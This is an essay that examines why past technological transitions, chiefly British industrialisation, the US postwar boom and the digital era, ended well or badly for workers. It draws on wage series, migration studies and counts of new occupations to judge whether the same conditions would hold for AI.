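# Why past technological transitions ended well for workers, and whether the same conditions hold for AI

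## The claim that past transitions were benign, and the conditions behind it

Since the middle of the eighteenth century, machines have taken over many kinds of human work, such as spinning, weaving, reaping and bookkeeping. People already feared the consequences before then. In 1589 Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she thought it would make beggars of her subjects, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the fear its modern name, technological unemployment. Yet most adults in rich countries still work for pay, and their wages buy far more than wages did in 1750.

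American farming is the usual example of a benign transition. About 41% of the US workforce farmed in 1900 and about 2% in 2000, according to Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* (2026). The people who left, or their descendants, went into factories, services and professions that had not existed when the tractor arrived. Susskind (2025), an economist who doubts that the pattern will last, still finds no lasting mass unemployment caused by technology since 1760 in Britain, the first country to industrialise.

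Many people conclude that artificial intelligence will follow the same pattern. David George, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argues this forcefully in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*, points out that the firm has billions of dollars in AI companies. That is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't refute it.

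*Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks spoken arguments about AI risk into chains of premises, traces the same argument in eight speakers. They argue that past technologies destroyed some jobs and created others, and that people keep inventing new kinds of work, often ones nobody foresaw. They expect AI to follow this pattern, so new jobs will make up for the lost ones. The premise that AI will follow the pattern is the weak one, because history supports it only if whatever produced the pattern is still in place.

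### Why a long record is not enough

A past pattern supports a forecast only to the extent that the conditions behind it persist. In *The Past and Future of Work*, Schneider and Vipond (2023) imagine an economist in 1750 with excellent data on the recent past and the statistical methods of the 2020s. That economist would still have failed to predict the upheaval of the following century, because the data predated it.

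The 1750 case also shows that an economy's scarce resource can change. In the lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia argues that land was the bottleneck for most of history and people were plentiful, until the Industrial Revolution reversed this and made labour scarce. On this view, the good record for workers began when labour became scarce, and a machine that could supply labour might end it.

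The outcome for workers therefore depends heavily on how much human work the machine can do. A *partial substitute* replaces people in some tasks, while a *general substitute* replaces them in all or nearly all. Earlier machines were all partial substitutes. As Quartz notes, they took over specific, bounded tasks and left judgement and the handling of ambiguity to people, and displaced workers could move towards the remaining work.

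General-purpose AI can do tasks from many occupations without being built for each one. The main example is the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports a March 2026 test on professional tasks that take people seven hours on average, in which expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as good as or better than a human professional's 83% of the time. On freelance projects that take a person several days, the best system that month met the human standard in only about 4% of cases. Stronger models have come out since, and top engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic say their own coding is almost entirely automated. AI is still only a partial substitute for workers, but the range of tasks it can do grows within months, while the tractor's barely changed in decades.

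### What "benign" means

A transition is benign if employment, real wages and labour's share of income hold up or recover afterwards. These measures can move in different directions.

Employment is best measured as the share of working-age people with paid work, because a headcount misleads when the population is growing. *The jobs apocalypse* (The Economist, 2026) reports that the number of Britons in work rose from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, but the population was also growing fast. The real wage is the wage adjusted for prices. The labour share is the share of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital or land.

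Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and pays its workers 60. Machines then double output to 200, and the same workers get 80. Their real wages have risen by a third, but the labour share has fallen from 60% to 40%. Whether that transition was benign depends on which measure one uses, so Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* treats wages and the labour share as separate questions.

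Employment can also stay high while wages fall. *Five misunderstandings about AI’s labor impacts* explains that if employers want fewer workers, pay may drop until hiring is worthwhile again. People then leave work only when they prefer benefits or free time to the wage on offer. A low unemployment rate therefore doesn't rule out falling pay. Chandar argues in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that economists disagree partly because "net job losses" can refer to how many people work, how many hours they work or how much they earn.

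Whether a transition ended well also depends on which people we count and over how many years. British real wages barely moved between 1790 and 1840, a period longer than most working lives, and then they rose. George's essay presents the spreadsheet as a success because the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. We can't tell from those totals whether any of the bookkeepers became analysts. The relevant outcome here is *labour reabsorption*, meaning that displaced workers, or the people who would have entered their trades, find other paid work. A country can achieve this even if the displaced workers never recover, as long as their children find other work.

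### What a machine does to the demand for labour

Economists usually start with the task, a unit of work that a person or a machine can do. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that takes over one of them has three effects. The cash machine is a familiar example.

The *displacement effect* is the fall in demand for labour when a machine takes over a task. Cash machines, for example, took over handing out money, which was a large part of a bank teller's day. The average urban bank branch in the United States went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004, according to a count by the economist James Bessen reported in Quartz.

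Branches had also become cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, 43% more in urban areas. This is the *productivity effect*: automation makes output cheaper and people richer, and demand rises for the tasks that remain. (The extra demand need not appear in the same industry. Customers who save on banking may spend the money on restaurants.)

Meanwhile, tellers took on tasks that had been only a small part of their job or were new to it, such as explaining financial services to customers. The *reinstatement effect* is the rise in demand for labour that comes from new tasks that people do better than machines.

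Multiplied together, Bessen's two figures give about 93% as many urban tellers as before, so the new branches made up for most of the loss. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* reports that the overall number of tellers was higher after the machines spread. It also reports that teller employment fell as banking moved online, which people who cite the example tend to omit. Banking apps replace visits to the branch, which removes much of the work that cash machines had left to people.

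The productivity and reinstatement effects do not necessarily outweigh displacement. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one attendant. Output per worker rises, but customers don't buy many more groceries as a result, and three jobs are lost. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for the three effects in US industry data. They attribute the slowdown in employment growth over the preceding three decades, which predates generative AI, to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

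### The lump-of-labour fallacy

Critics often accuse people who predict mass unemployment of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. The name goes back to the British economist David Schloss, who in 1892 came across a dock worker who was making washers with a machine and felt guilty about the extra output, as though it took work from someone else. Susskind's account of the story appears on the economics blog Angry Bear.

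Estimating job losses by adding up the tasks that AI can do is a mistake because it leaves out the productivity and reinstatement effects. Keynes expected people to settle for a 15-hour week once machines had made them rich enough, but they found new things to want.

Correcting the lump of labour fallacy shows that the amount of work can grow, but not that people will do the added work. Susskind calls the assumption that they will the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". HRM Online quotes the example of satellite navigation, which makes a human driver better at driving. Once software does the driving, satnav makes the software better instead, and no driver earns anything from the improvement.

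A stronger reply rests on comparative advantage. Even a machine that beats people at everything has limited hours, so its owner does best to use it where its lead is largest and leave the rest to people. *Automation and AI* (2025), a set of slides from the International Economic Association, makes this argument against forecasters who assume that robots will do whatever they can do. The reasoning is sound, but it guarantees only *some* work at *some* wage. If machine time becomes cheap enough, the wage at which a person is still worth hiring may be very low. The formal models differ. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages collapse once machines can do every task, while Forethought finds that wages rise in the most straightforward model.

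### Three conditions

If neither the record nor the fallacy settles the matter, we need to ask what kept the balance in workers' favour for so long. Three circumstances recur in the histories.

Displaced workers had somewhere new to go. This *frontier expansion* has two forms. The geographical frontier is new land and new countries, such as the Americas for nineteenth-century Europeans. The occupational frontier is new kinds of job. Tawil and many optimists cite the figure that 60% of Americans' jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This shows that many new occupations appeared after 1940, but not that displaced workers were the ones who moved into them, or that new occupations must always need people. In early industrial England, many home spinners who lost their work to machines in the 1770s could turn to weaving, but when the power loom displaced the weavers a generation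 later, they had nowhere to go, as Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* describes.

The geographical frontier would fail if there were no open region where people were scarce and AI was not competing with them. That is easier to imagine with software than with looms, because an employer can use software wherever there is a connection. The occupational frontier would fail if AI could do new tasks about as soon as they appeared, or learned them faster than people retrained. Schneider and Vipond identify this as the central claim of those who expect permanent unemployment.

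Buyers also still needed *human-specific work*. Some of this work stays with people because no machine can do it, and some because buyers prefer a person even where a machine would do. Korinek's examples of the second kind, in Knowable Magazine, are psychotherapists, childcare providers and religious counsellors. The IEA slides add moral limits, where people do not trust a machine with the decision. These are most like preferences, since they depend on what people will accept rather than on what the machine can do.

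Technical protection fails if AI and robots can do every task as well as people for less than a person needs to live on. Protection from buyers' preference for human work could survive that, but it fails if buyers stop caring who does the work, or care only about services that would employ a small part of the population. Progress in AI directly erodes technical protection, but it could strengthen or weaken the preference for human work.

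Technologies also spread slowly. The tractor's *diffusion*, from first use to general use, took generations, so farm work could shrink largely because young people never took it up. The Economist cites the economist Robert Gordon's finding that income per person in the world's leading economy has never grown by more than about 2.5% a year since 1300, and infers that job destruction was slow for the same reason.

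This condition fails if firms can replace workers across many occupations within a few years, faster than people can retrain or retire. Chicago Booth Review reports that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. That is a warning sign, though employees using chatbots is still far from firms operating without employees. Rapid change also doesn't necessarily hurt workers. In the middle of the twentieth century, the share of American jobs shifting between industries or occupations was at times more than twice today's, yet wages rose because there was plenty of work to move into. If both frontiers closed and human-specific work ran out, slow diffusion would only delay the harm to workers.

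### Two rival explanations

Those three conditions may get too much of the credit, and one rival account gives more of it to workers' bargaining power. According to Harvard Business Review's *AI Is Making Economists Rethink the Story of Automation*, broad gains depend on new jobs and on whether workers have a voice in how employers use the technology. England's politics changed after the weavers' collapse: Manchester gained seats in Parliament in 1832, a Factory Act with inspectors followed in 1833, and the repeal of the grain tariffs in the 1840s made food cheaper. If this account is right, new occupations were not enough on their own, and the outcome with AI depends partly on whether workers keep any leverage. Strikes put little pressure on an employer who can operate without the strikers, so if AI makes that possible, workers would have to rely on votes.

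The other rival explanation is the growth of capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. *AGI will not make labor worthless* describes how automation raises the return on investment, so firms build more machines, and each remaining worker has more equipment and therefore produces and earns more. Wages could rise this way even if no new occupations appeared. Whether this carries over to AI depends on whether the new capital needs people to work with it, and on whether investment keeps pace with automation. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can fall well before machines can do everything if automation frees workers faster than investment can equip them.

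## Wage and employment series from past transitions

The most direct way to test whether a transition harmed workers is to track wages, output and employment over a century. Economic historians have done this most thoroughly for Britain, but they still disagree about what happened to workers there before 1840.

### Engels' pause

In *Engels’ pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He named this long wage stagnation after Friedrich Engels, who argued in 1845 that English factory owners were getting rich at their workers' expense.

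Real wages then grew faster than output per worker, rising 123% between 1840 and 1900 while output per worker rose 90%. From 1780 to 1900, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and wages about 2.5-fold, so wages nearly caught up, but only by the end of the century. The worst period for wages was 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew 0.63% a year and real wages did not grow. Labour's share of national income fell by roughly ten percentage points in the first half of the century and returned to its old level only around 1900.

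Allen's explanation is about capital. He models an invention as if it multiplied the workforce, so a worker who can now do what 1.3 workers did before counts as 1.3 workers. The extra "effective" workers need machines and buildings, and as towns grew they also needed houses and streets. Firms could hardly replace this capital with labour. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at about 0.2 in 1810. At zero, each worker would need a fixed amount of capital and would add nothing to output without it.

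When invention sped up after 1800, capital became scarce relative to the effective workforce, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so investment had to come from the owners of capital and land. Allen estimates that they saved about 20% of profits and 14% of rents, so a shift of income towards profits raised investment. Applying those rates to his income shares gives investment of about 7.6% of national income in 1800 and 9.3% in 1840. This rise was modest, and the capital stock did not catch up until the middle of the century. Once capital was growing as fast as the effective workforce, wages grew with productivity.

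Allen fitted the model to the income shares of only two years, 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the pause in wages between them and roughly tracked the period up to 1913. When he reran it without Britain's population growth, the pause disappeared, because investors had fewer additional people to equip. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so population growth can't be the whole explanation. Emigration and cheap American grain also helped wages later in the century, though Allen thinks they mattered less than capital.

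If Allen is right, investment eventually raised wages because nineteenth-century machines needed people to run them. Investment in AI might not raise wages if the new capital did the work by itself.

### Crafts's reply and the choice of price index

Nicholas Crafts, whose estimates of British growth Allen had used, thought the pause was much smaller. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) first corrected Allen's arithmetic. Allen's method gives a 39% rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840, not 46%, and his cost-of-living index gives an 18% rise in wages, not 12%. Crafts then redid the comparison with annual national income estimates that Stephen Broadberry and colleagues published in 2015, after Allen's paper.

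Much of the remaining dispute is about which prices to use to adjust wages. Suppose a firm makes cloth and its workers spend their wages on bread. Output per worker doubles, the price of cloth halves, and the price of bread and the money wage stay the same. The workers can buy no more bread than before, so their *consumption wage*, the wage measured against the cost of living, is flat. Their *product wage*, the wage measured against the price of what they make, has doubled. The firm's revenue per worker hasn't changed, so it still pays out the same share of its revenue in wages.

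In the early nineteenth century, Britain sold cotton goods whose prices were falling fast, while its food was expensive. The Economist attributes the high food prices to war and tariffs on imported grain. Between 1801 and 1840, the quantity of imports that a given quantity of British exports could buy fell by more than 40%.

The labour share depends on the product wage, because it compares what employers pay with what the country produces:

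labour share = (w ÷ p) ÷ (Y ÷ L)

Here *w* is the money wage, *p* is the average price of everything the country produces, *Y* is real output and *L* is the number of workers. Allen had no good series for *p* and used the cost of living instead. The table shows Crafts's series, with the first three columns set to 100 in 1770, beside Allen's labour shares.

| Year | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage | Labour share, Crafts | Labour share, Allen |
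|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0% | 56.5% |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0% | 48.3% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2% | 49.0% |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2% | 44.4% |

In Crafts's figures, the product wage nearly kept up with output per worker, and labour's share of income dipped only in the late eighteenth century. Capital's share rose from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% to under 9%.

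Allen had partly anticipated the objection by also calculating labour's share from money values, which need no price index. It still fell, from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. The remaining disagreement is about the size of national income in money terms, and on this the later evidence favours Crafts. In 2019 Allen himself used social tables, which are estimates from the period of how many families belonged to each class and what they earned. They put labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

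The evidence that the purchasing power of wages lagged behind output per worker is better, but the size of the lag is uncertain. Crafts, using Allen's wage series, finds that output per worker rose by 44% between 1770 and 1840 and the consumption wage by 27%. Across different historians' wage and price series, the estimated rise in consumption wages from 1780 to 1840 ranges from 12% to 46.5%, and at the top of that range wages grew faster than output per worker. Neither Allen nor Crafts accepts the most optimistic series, and Allen argues that even that series shows a pause, though a milder one.

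Crafts also argues that there was less technical progress to share than the famous inventions suggest. *Total factor productivity* growth, the usual proxy for technical progress, is the part of output growth that growth in labour, capital and land doesn't account for. Allen estimated it at 0.69% a year between 1800 and 1830, while Crafts's main estimate is 0.38%. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13% of workers. Steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, and its largest effect came nearly a century after James Watt's patent.

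Meanwhile the population was growing about three times as fast as it had before 1770. Crafts and Mills (2023), in *Considering the counterfactual*, estimate that wages could hold steady with population growth of up to 0.4% a year before 1760 and up to 1.5% afterwards. On this view, stagnant wages were a fairly good result, since the same population growth would have made earlier generations much poorer.

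Crafts concludes that Britain offers no precedent for rapid labour-saving change. This is a problem for optimists about AI as well as pessimists, because if Britain never went through such a change, its later prosperity can't show that workers recover from one.

### Employment

Employment held up better than wages. Crafts, in *How Does Technological Progress Impact Work?*, puts population growth at 0.8% a year from 1760 to 1800 and 1.4% a year from then until 1860. At those rates, the population roughly tripled, while the number of people in work rose almost as much, about 2.7-fold. The Economist reports that unemployment generally stayed modest, and that the mix of occupations changed little until the 1850s and after that only about as fast as it does today.

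Cotton was Britain's most mechanised industry, yet cheaper cloth created jobs as long as sales, many of them abroad, grew faster than output per worker. An industry's employment growth is roughly its output growth minus its growth in output per worker. From 1760 to 1800, cotton output grew by 7.3% a year and output per worker by 2.3%, so employment grew by 5%. From 1830 to 1860, output still grew by 5% a year, but output per worker grew by 4.9%, so employment barely grew.

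The share of families in the lower middle class rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846, which Crafts takes as a sign of new tasks. Such totals can improve even when workers in a single trade face disaster, as the handloom weavers did. They also leave out living conditions. In the 1860s, life expectancy at birth was 33 years in Britain's large towns and over 46 in the countryside, yet a worker who moved to a town for a higher wage appears in the wage series only as a gain.

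### The United States since 1945

For about a quarter of a century after the Second World War, the typical American worker's pay grew roughly in line with output per hour, and labour's share of income was fairly stable. By these measures, mid-century mechanisation and early computing were benign for workers. These trends changed in the 1970s.

Since then median pay has grown much more slowly than productivity, and labour's share of income has fallen, most clearly after 2000. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that real wages have fallen significantly for less educated Americans since 1980. Employment held up, so the digital transition looks like a success if judged only by jobs.

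British wage growth slowed at about the same time. In Crafts's figures, real wages grew by 3.2% a year from 1950 to 1973, faster than output per person, and by 1.2% a year from 1973 to 2001, slower than output per person.

American consumer prices have risen faster than the prices of what American firms produce, so part of the gap between pay and productivity comes from the choice of price index, as the gap in Crafts's table does. That choice can't explain the fall in labour's share, which doesn't depend on the cost of living, or the widening pay gap between the median worker and the highest paid.

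Economists disagree about how much technology has contributed to slow wage growth and labour's falling share of income. Several of the papers that Crafts reviews attribute a substantial part of the fall in labour's share in rich countries to technology, because machines took over routine tasks and capital became cheaper. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024) argues that technology had little to do with slow wage growth and that policy was responsible, including the decline of unions and the erosion of the federal minimum wage. Inequality has risen in most rich countries since the 1980s, which suggests a common cause such as technology, but countries' experiences differed, so policy may also have mattered.

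### Bargaining power

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson think technology and power both affected wages in the 1820s, as they have since 1980. They start by distinguishing average productivity, or output per worker, from marginal productivity, the output one more worker would add. Employers consider marginal productivity when deciding whether to hire. Suppose ten people pack 1,000 boxes a day, and then a machine lets four people pack the same 1,000. Output per worker rises from 100 boxes to 250, but a fifth worker would add almost nothing, so the firm has no reason to offer more pay to attract one.

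In their account, wages follow productivity when technology raises the demand for workers and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. Technology raises that demand either by creating new tasks or by leading related industries to hire.

Some researchers argue that before the 1830s, industrialisation in Britain created few new tasks for workers, and workers had little bargaining power. Cotton grew from about 1% of the economy in the early 1780s to 7% or 8% by 1813. Yet a cotton factory worker earned 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 pence in 1820, which was about 10% less after inflation. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and factory owners agreed among themselves not to hire people who had quit a neighbouring mill. After about 1850, railways, heavy industry and standardised manufacturing brought new tasks, and workers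 gained unions and wider voting rights.

Acemoglu and Johnson also recount that David Ricardo, the leading economist of the time, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery didn't reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he argued in a new chapter of his main book that machinery could harm workers, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need labour.

Two later publications apply this argument to AI. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), from the Stone Center, the two economists' research centre at MIT, concludes that workers are likely to share in AI's gains only if it gives them new tasks and they have bargaining power. Acemoglu (2026), in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, calls for developers to shift from excessive automation to "pro-worker AI".

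That August, The Economist attacked his work. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’* reports that the magazine quoted an unnamed economist who accused him of using models to promote populist policies that had already failed. *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, defended him but called his proposals too vague. The dispute was largely about his politics and policy advice, and does little to settle the historical questions.

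The historical objections are more serious, and one of them concerns timing. The Chartists, who campaigned for working men's right to vote, gained ground only once wages were already growing in the 1840s, according to The Economist, and most working men in towns could not vote until 1867. If wages rose first, political power can't have started the rise, though it may have helped keep the gains shared afterwards.

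If Crafts's figures are right, labour's share of national income hardly changed even when workers were weak, which leaves little for bargaining power to explain at the national level. It could still explain what happened in the cotton industry. But fast population growth and displaced workers looking for jobs would also have kept factory wages flat, even if employers had no special power over them.

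Britain gained new tasks, unions, wider voting rights and a larger capital stock within a few decades, so one country's wage series isn't enough to separate their effects. Acemoglu and Johnson's account seems more convincing for the period since 1980, when unions weakened as computers spread, but those two changes also overlapped.

### How much so few cases can show

The wage and employment record covers about three transitions: British industrialisation, the mid-century boom, and the spread of digital technology since 1980. Only the mid-century boom clearly benefited workers on every measure within their own working lives. The evidence for British industrialisation is partly reconstructed, because Allen had estimates of national output for only five years between 1760 and 1860 and filled in the years between them.

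All three happened in economies that were growing slowly compared with what some people expect from AI. In Crafts's series, British output per worker grew by less than 1% a year on average in each part of the century after 1770. He estimates that steam at its peak added about 0.4 percentage points to the annual growth of output per worker in Britain. In the United States, electricity added about 0.6 points in the 1920s, and computing and communications added about 1.5 between 1995 and 2004, by his estimates.

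Acemoglu expects AI's effect to stay well inside the range of past transitions. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.55% in total over ten years. If he is right, the wage and employment series from those transitions are a reasonable guide to AI's overall effect. But *Why I Didn’t Sign the “We Must Act Now” Statement (Yet)* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a statement in which a group of economists, many of them prominent, warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. No wage series covers a change that large and fast.

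The British evidence doesn't settle whether faster change would be better or worse for workers. Crafts believes British workers would have gained from faster technical progress, along with more capital to work with, because slow productivity growth held their wages down. In Allen's model, faster progress makes capital scarcer and moves income towards its owners until investment catches up. Both could be right about Britain, since Crafts assumes capital grows too.

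## Where displaced workers went: emigration, land and new occupations

National wage and employment series show how workers did on average, but not where those displaced by machines went. Some emigrated or looked for land. Others found work in their own country, sometimes in occupations that had barely existed a generation earlier. To judge whether AI would remove these options, we need to know how much each helped.

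### Emigration

Almost 60 million Europeans left for the New World in the half century or so before the First World War, according to *The Economics of Mass Migration* (Williamson, 1998). Most were young men, and most went for better pay. Emigration could help both the workers who left, by raising their pay, and those who stayed, by reducing competition for jobs.

Measuring the second effect takes a model because immigrants came to America mostly during booms, when wages were rising anyway, so a simple comparison of wages and arrivals would suggest that immigration raises wages. The economic historians Jeffrey Williamson and Alan Taylor estimated how large each country's workforce would have been without migration, then converted the difference into a change in wages. By 1910, migration since 1870 had enlarged the New World's labour force by 49% and reduced that of the emigrant countries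 around the edge of Europe by 22%. Williamson concludes that migration alone can explain about 70% of the narrowing of wage gaps across the Atlantic economy in the late nineteenth century.

*Mass Migration, Commodity Market Integration and Real Wage Convergence* (Williamson, O'Rourke and Hatton, 1993) uses one model of the British economy and one of the American to estimate what would have happened with no migration after 1870. Britain would have had 16% more workers in 1910, and the United States 27% fewer, counting the migrants' children. British real wages would have been 12.2% lower, because the same land, machines and techniques would have been spread over more people. American wages would have been 34% higher. Americans would then have earned about 147% more than Britons in 1910, compared with the actual gap of about 62% (1.62 × 1.34 ÷ 0.878 ≈ 2.47).

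Emigration raised British wages by about 14% over forty years. It probably raised wages more in Sweden, where it cut population growth by 44% between 1871 and 1890. The three economists cite an estimate that emigration raised Swedish real wages by 4.9% per decade in the 1870s and 1880s.

These figures depend on whether capital moved too. Suppose 100 workers share 100 machines and ten of the workers emigrate. The 90 who stay have about 1.1 machines each, so each produces more and can earn more. If investors then ship ten machines to the emigrants' new country, the workers at home again have one machine each and most of their gain disappears. The 12.2% figure assumes that no capital moved, but British investors sent large sums abroad in this period, so the figure is probably too high. Williamson and colleagues found this objection more convincing than the others they considered, such as the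 possibility that immigrants and American workers did different jobs.

Even a 14% wage gain from emigration is small beside the rise in British wages, which more than doubled between 1840 and 1900 in Robert Allen's series. Emigration also came too late to have ended the long wage stagnation before 1840. Williamson describes the Atlantic economy as having very little mass migration in the first half of the nineteenth century.

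Emigration did little for the people in most trouble. The poorest workers in the poorest regions had the most to gain from leaving, but they rarely left because they couldn't pay for the journey. Emigration rose as countries industrialised, because higher wages at home and money from relatives abroad helped more people afford the fare. A handloom weaver whose earnings had collapsed was therefore unlikely to emigrate.

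Emigration also depended on the consent of the receiving countries, which they withdrew. In the 1993 model, American wages in 1910 were about a quarter lower than they would have been without immigration. Between 1870 and 1913, American unskilled wages fell by more than half relative to the price of farmland. Williamson found that New World governments tightened immigration policy when unskilled workers became worse off relative to others. The United States adopted quotas in 1921.

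To emigrate, an accountant who lost work to AI would need a country that let foreign accountants in, and employers there would probably be using the same software.

### Land and customers

The American West was the other part of the geographical frontier. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that free land had given eastern workers a way out. According to this *safety-valve* thesis, poorly paid city workers could go west and farm, and employers who knew this had to pay more.

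Historians found that few industrial workers moved to the American West to farm. A farm needed fences, tools, animals and enough food to last until the first harvest. Clarence Danhof estimated in 1941 that setting one up in the 1850s cost about $1,000, several years' pay for a labourer. Fred Shannon argued in 1945 that about twenty farm people moved to town for every industrial worker who moved to the land. The West may still have helped city workers indirectly, by attracting farmers' children and immigrants who would otherwise have competed with them for jobs.

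European workers gained from American land even if they never emigrated. Freight rates between the continents fell by 1.5% a year from 1840 to 1910, or about two-thirds in all, and cheaper grain let workers buy more with their wages. It also hurt landowners, and British wages rose 2.7-fold relative to farmland values between 1870 and the First World War.

Allen also thinks western settlement and imperial markets sustained manufacturing. Settlers and colonies bought cloth, tools and rails, so factories could keep hiring even as each worker produced more. British cotton fits this account, since output per worker rose so fast after 1830 that the mills would have cut jobs if sales abroad had stalled. But cheap British cloth also took customers from hand spinners and weavers in India, who do not appear in British employment figures. A country that sells AI services could similarly keep its own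 people in work while the countries that buy those services lose jobs.

Some countries industrialised without mass emigration. France sent few people overseas relative to its population. South Korea, which industrialised from the 1960s, had neither mass emigration nor an empire, yet its farm workers moved into other jobs and its wages rose quickly. It relied heavily on exports, however, so its history is weaker evidence that a country can industrialise without foreign customers.

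The United States after 1945 may be the clearest case of displaced workers finding other occupations within their own country. Farming's share of the workforce fell from 16% in 1945 to 4% in 1970, according to Quartz, when there was no new land to settle. American pay also kept up with productivity in those years. Emigration and new land therefore seem to have been helpful but not essential, and the case for optimism about AI rests mostly on workers moving into other occupations.

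### How economists count new occupations

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60% of American workers are now in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The estimate relies on US Census Bureau records of when each kind of job appeared.

Census respondents describe their jobs in their own words. Clerks sort the answers using an index of tens of thousands of job titles, and the Census Bureau adds unfamiliar titles that appear often enough. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 and discarded additions that only reworded an old title. For example, they didn't count "software applications developer" as new because "software developer" was already there.

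A new title in the occupation index shows that a kind of work had become common enough to list. "Mental-health counselor" entered the index in 1970 and "sommelier" in 2010, though people had done both jobs before. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and inventors of aeroplanes in the 1910 census, but "airplane designer" did not enter the index until the 1950 edition.

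The Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each title, so the 60% figure assumes that workers are spread evenly across the titles in their occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the method assigns 5% of its workers to new work. The same economists later checked this against what individual people had written on their forms. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 held titles added since 1970, while the older method gives about one in three.

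The new count is conservative because it counts doubtful matches as old work, and it covers a shorter period, so it can't replace the 60% figure. But it suggests that 60% is too high, perhaps by a lot.

It also gives a rough idea of how fast workers move into new occupations. The 18.3% had accumulated over about five decades, and in 1950, 7.2% of workers held titles from the previous two decades. Both figures average about 3.6% of the workforce per decade, although Autor and colleagues warn that people don't move into new titles at a steady pace. American farming lost nearly five percentage points of the workforce per decade between 1945 and 1970. Even if former farm workers had taken every job with a new title, many would still have needed work in occupations that already existed. Growth in old occupations, which is missing from the popular story about new jobs, must therefore have absorbed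 many of the people who left the land.

### Who got the new work

The 2026 study also followed individual workers from the 1940 census to the 1950 one and found that new work went disproportionately to people who already had it. Of those with a new job title in 1940, 19% held a new title in 1950, often a different and newer one, compared with 7.2% of those who had an established title in 1940.

In both 1950 and the recent data, workers under 30 were the most likely to hold new job titles and those aged 55 to 64 the least. Graduates were more likely to hold them than non-graduates, even within the same detailed occupation, and city dwellers more likely than country people. So a middle-aged worker who had lost a trade was among the least likely to benefit. This fits the view that reabsorption happened largely between generations, with the children of displaced workers taking the new jobs.

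The kind of new work also changed. In 1950, more than four in ten people with new job titles worked in production or clerical jobs, near the middle of the pay scale. In the recent data, more than four in ten work in professional or managerial occupations, the two highest-paid groups. Americans without a college education got few of those jobs. Autor and colleagues found that as new middle-paid work declined after 1980, these workers' new work was mostly in low-paid personal and health services.

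So new occupations kept appearing after 1980, but many workers ended up in worse jobs. Optimists who cite the 60% figure as evidence about AI should say which of these two periods they expect AI to resemble.

### Which technologies create new work

The 2024 study used patents to find out why new job titles appear in some occupations and not in others. It compared the text of every US utility patent issued between 1920 and 2018 with each occupation's list of job titles, which indicates what the occupation produces, and with the description of its tasks in a government dictionary of jobs. Software converted each text into numbers that represent the meaning of its words, so texts on related subjects get similar numbers even if they share no vocabulary. The economists kept the closest 15% of matches.

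A patent that resembled an occupation's output counted as *augmentation*, a technology that makes the output better or more varied. A patent that resembled the occupation's tasks counted as *automation*. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matched the output of the occupation that includes nail technicians, and a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matched the tasks of mail handlers. A patent could count as both.

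New job titles appeared mainly in occupations with many augmentation patents, while automation patents did not predict where they appeared. That result alone can't show that technology caused the change, since inventors may be drawn to growing occupations. The study therefore used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict the later ones, because a breakthrough can't be a response to hiring twenty years later. By this method, 10% more exposure to augmentation added about 0.36% to an occupation's employment growth over a decade, and 10% more exposure to automation subtracted about 0.42%.

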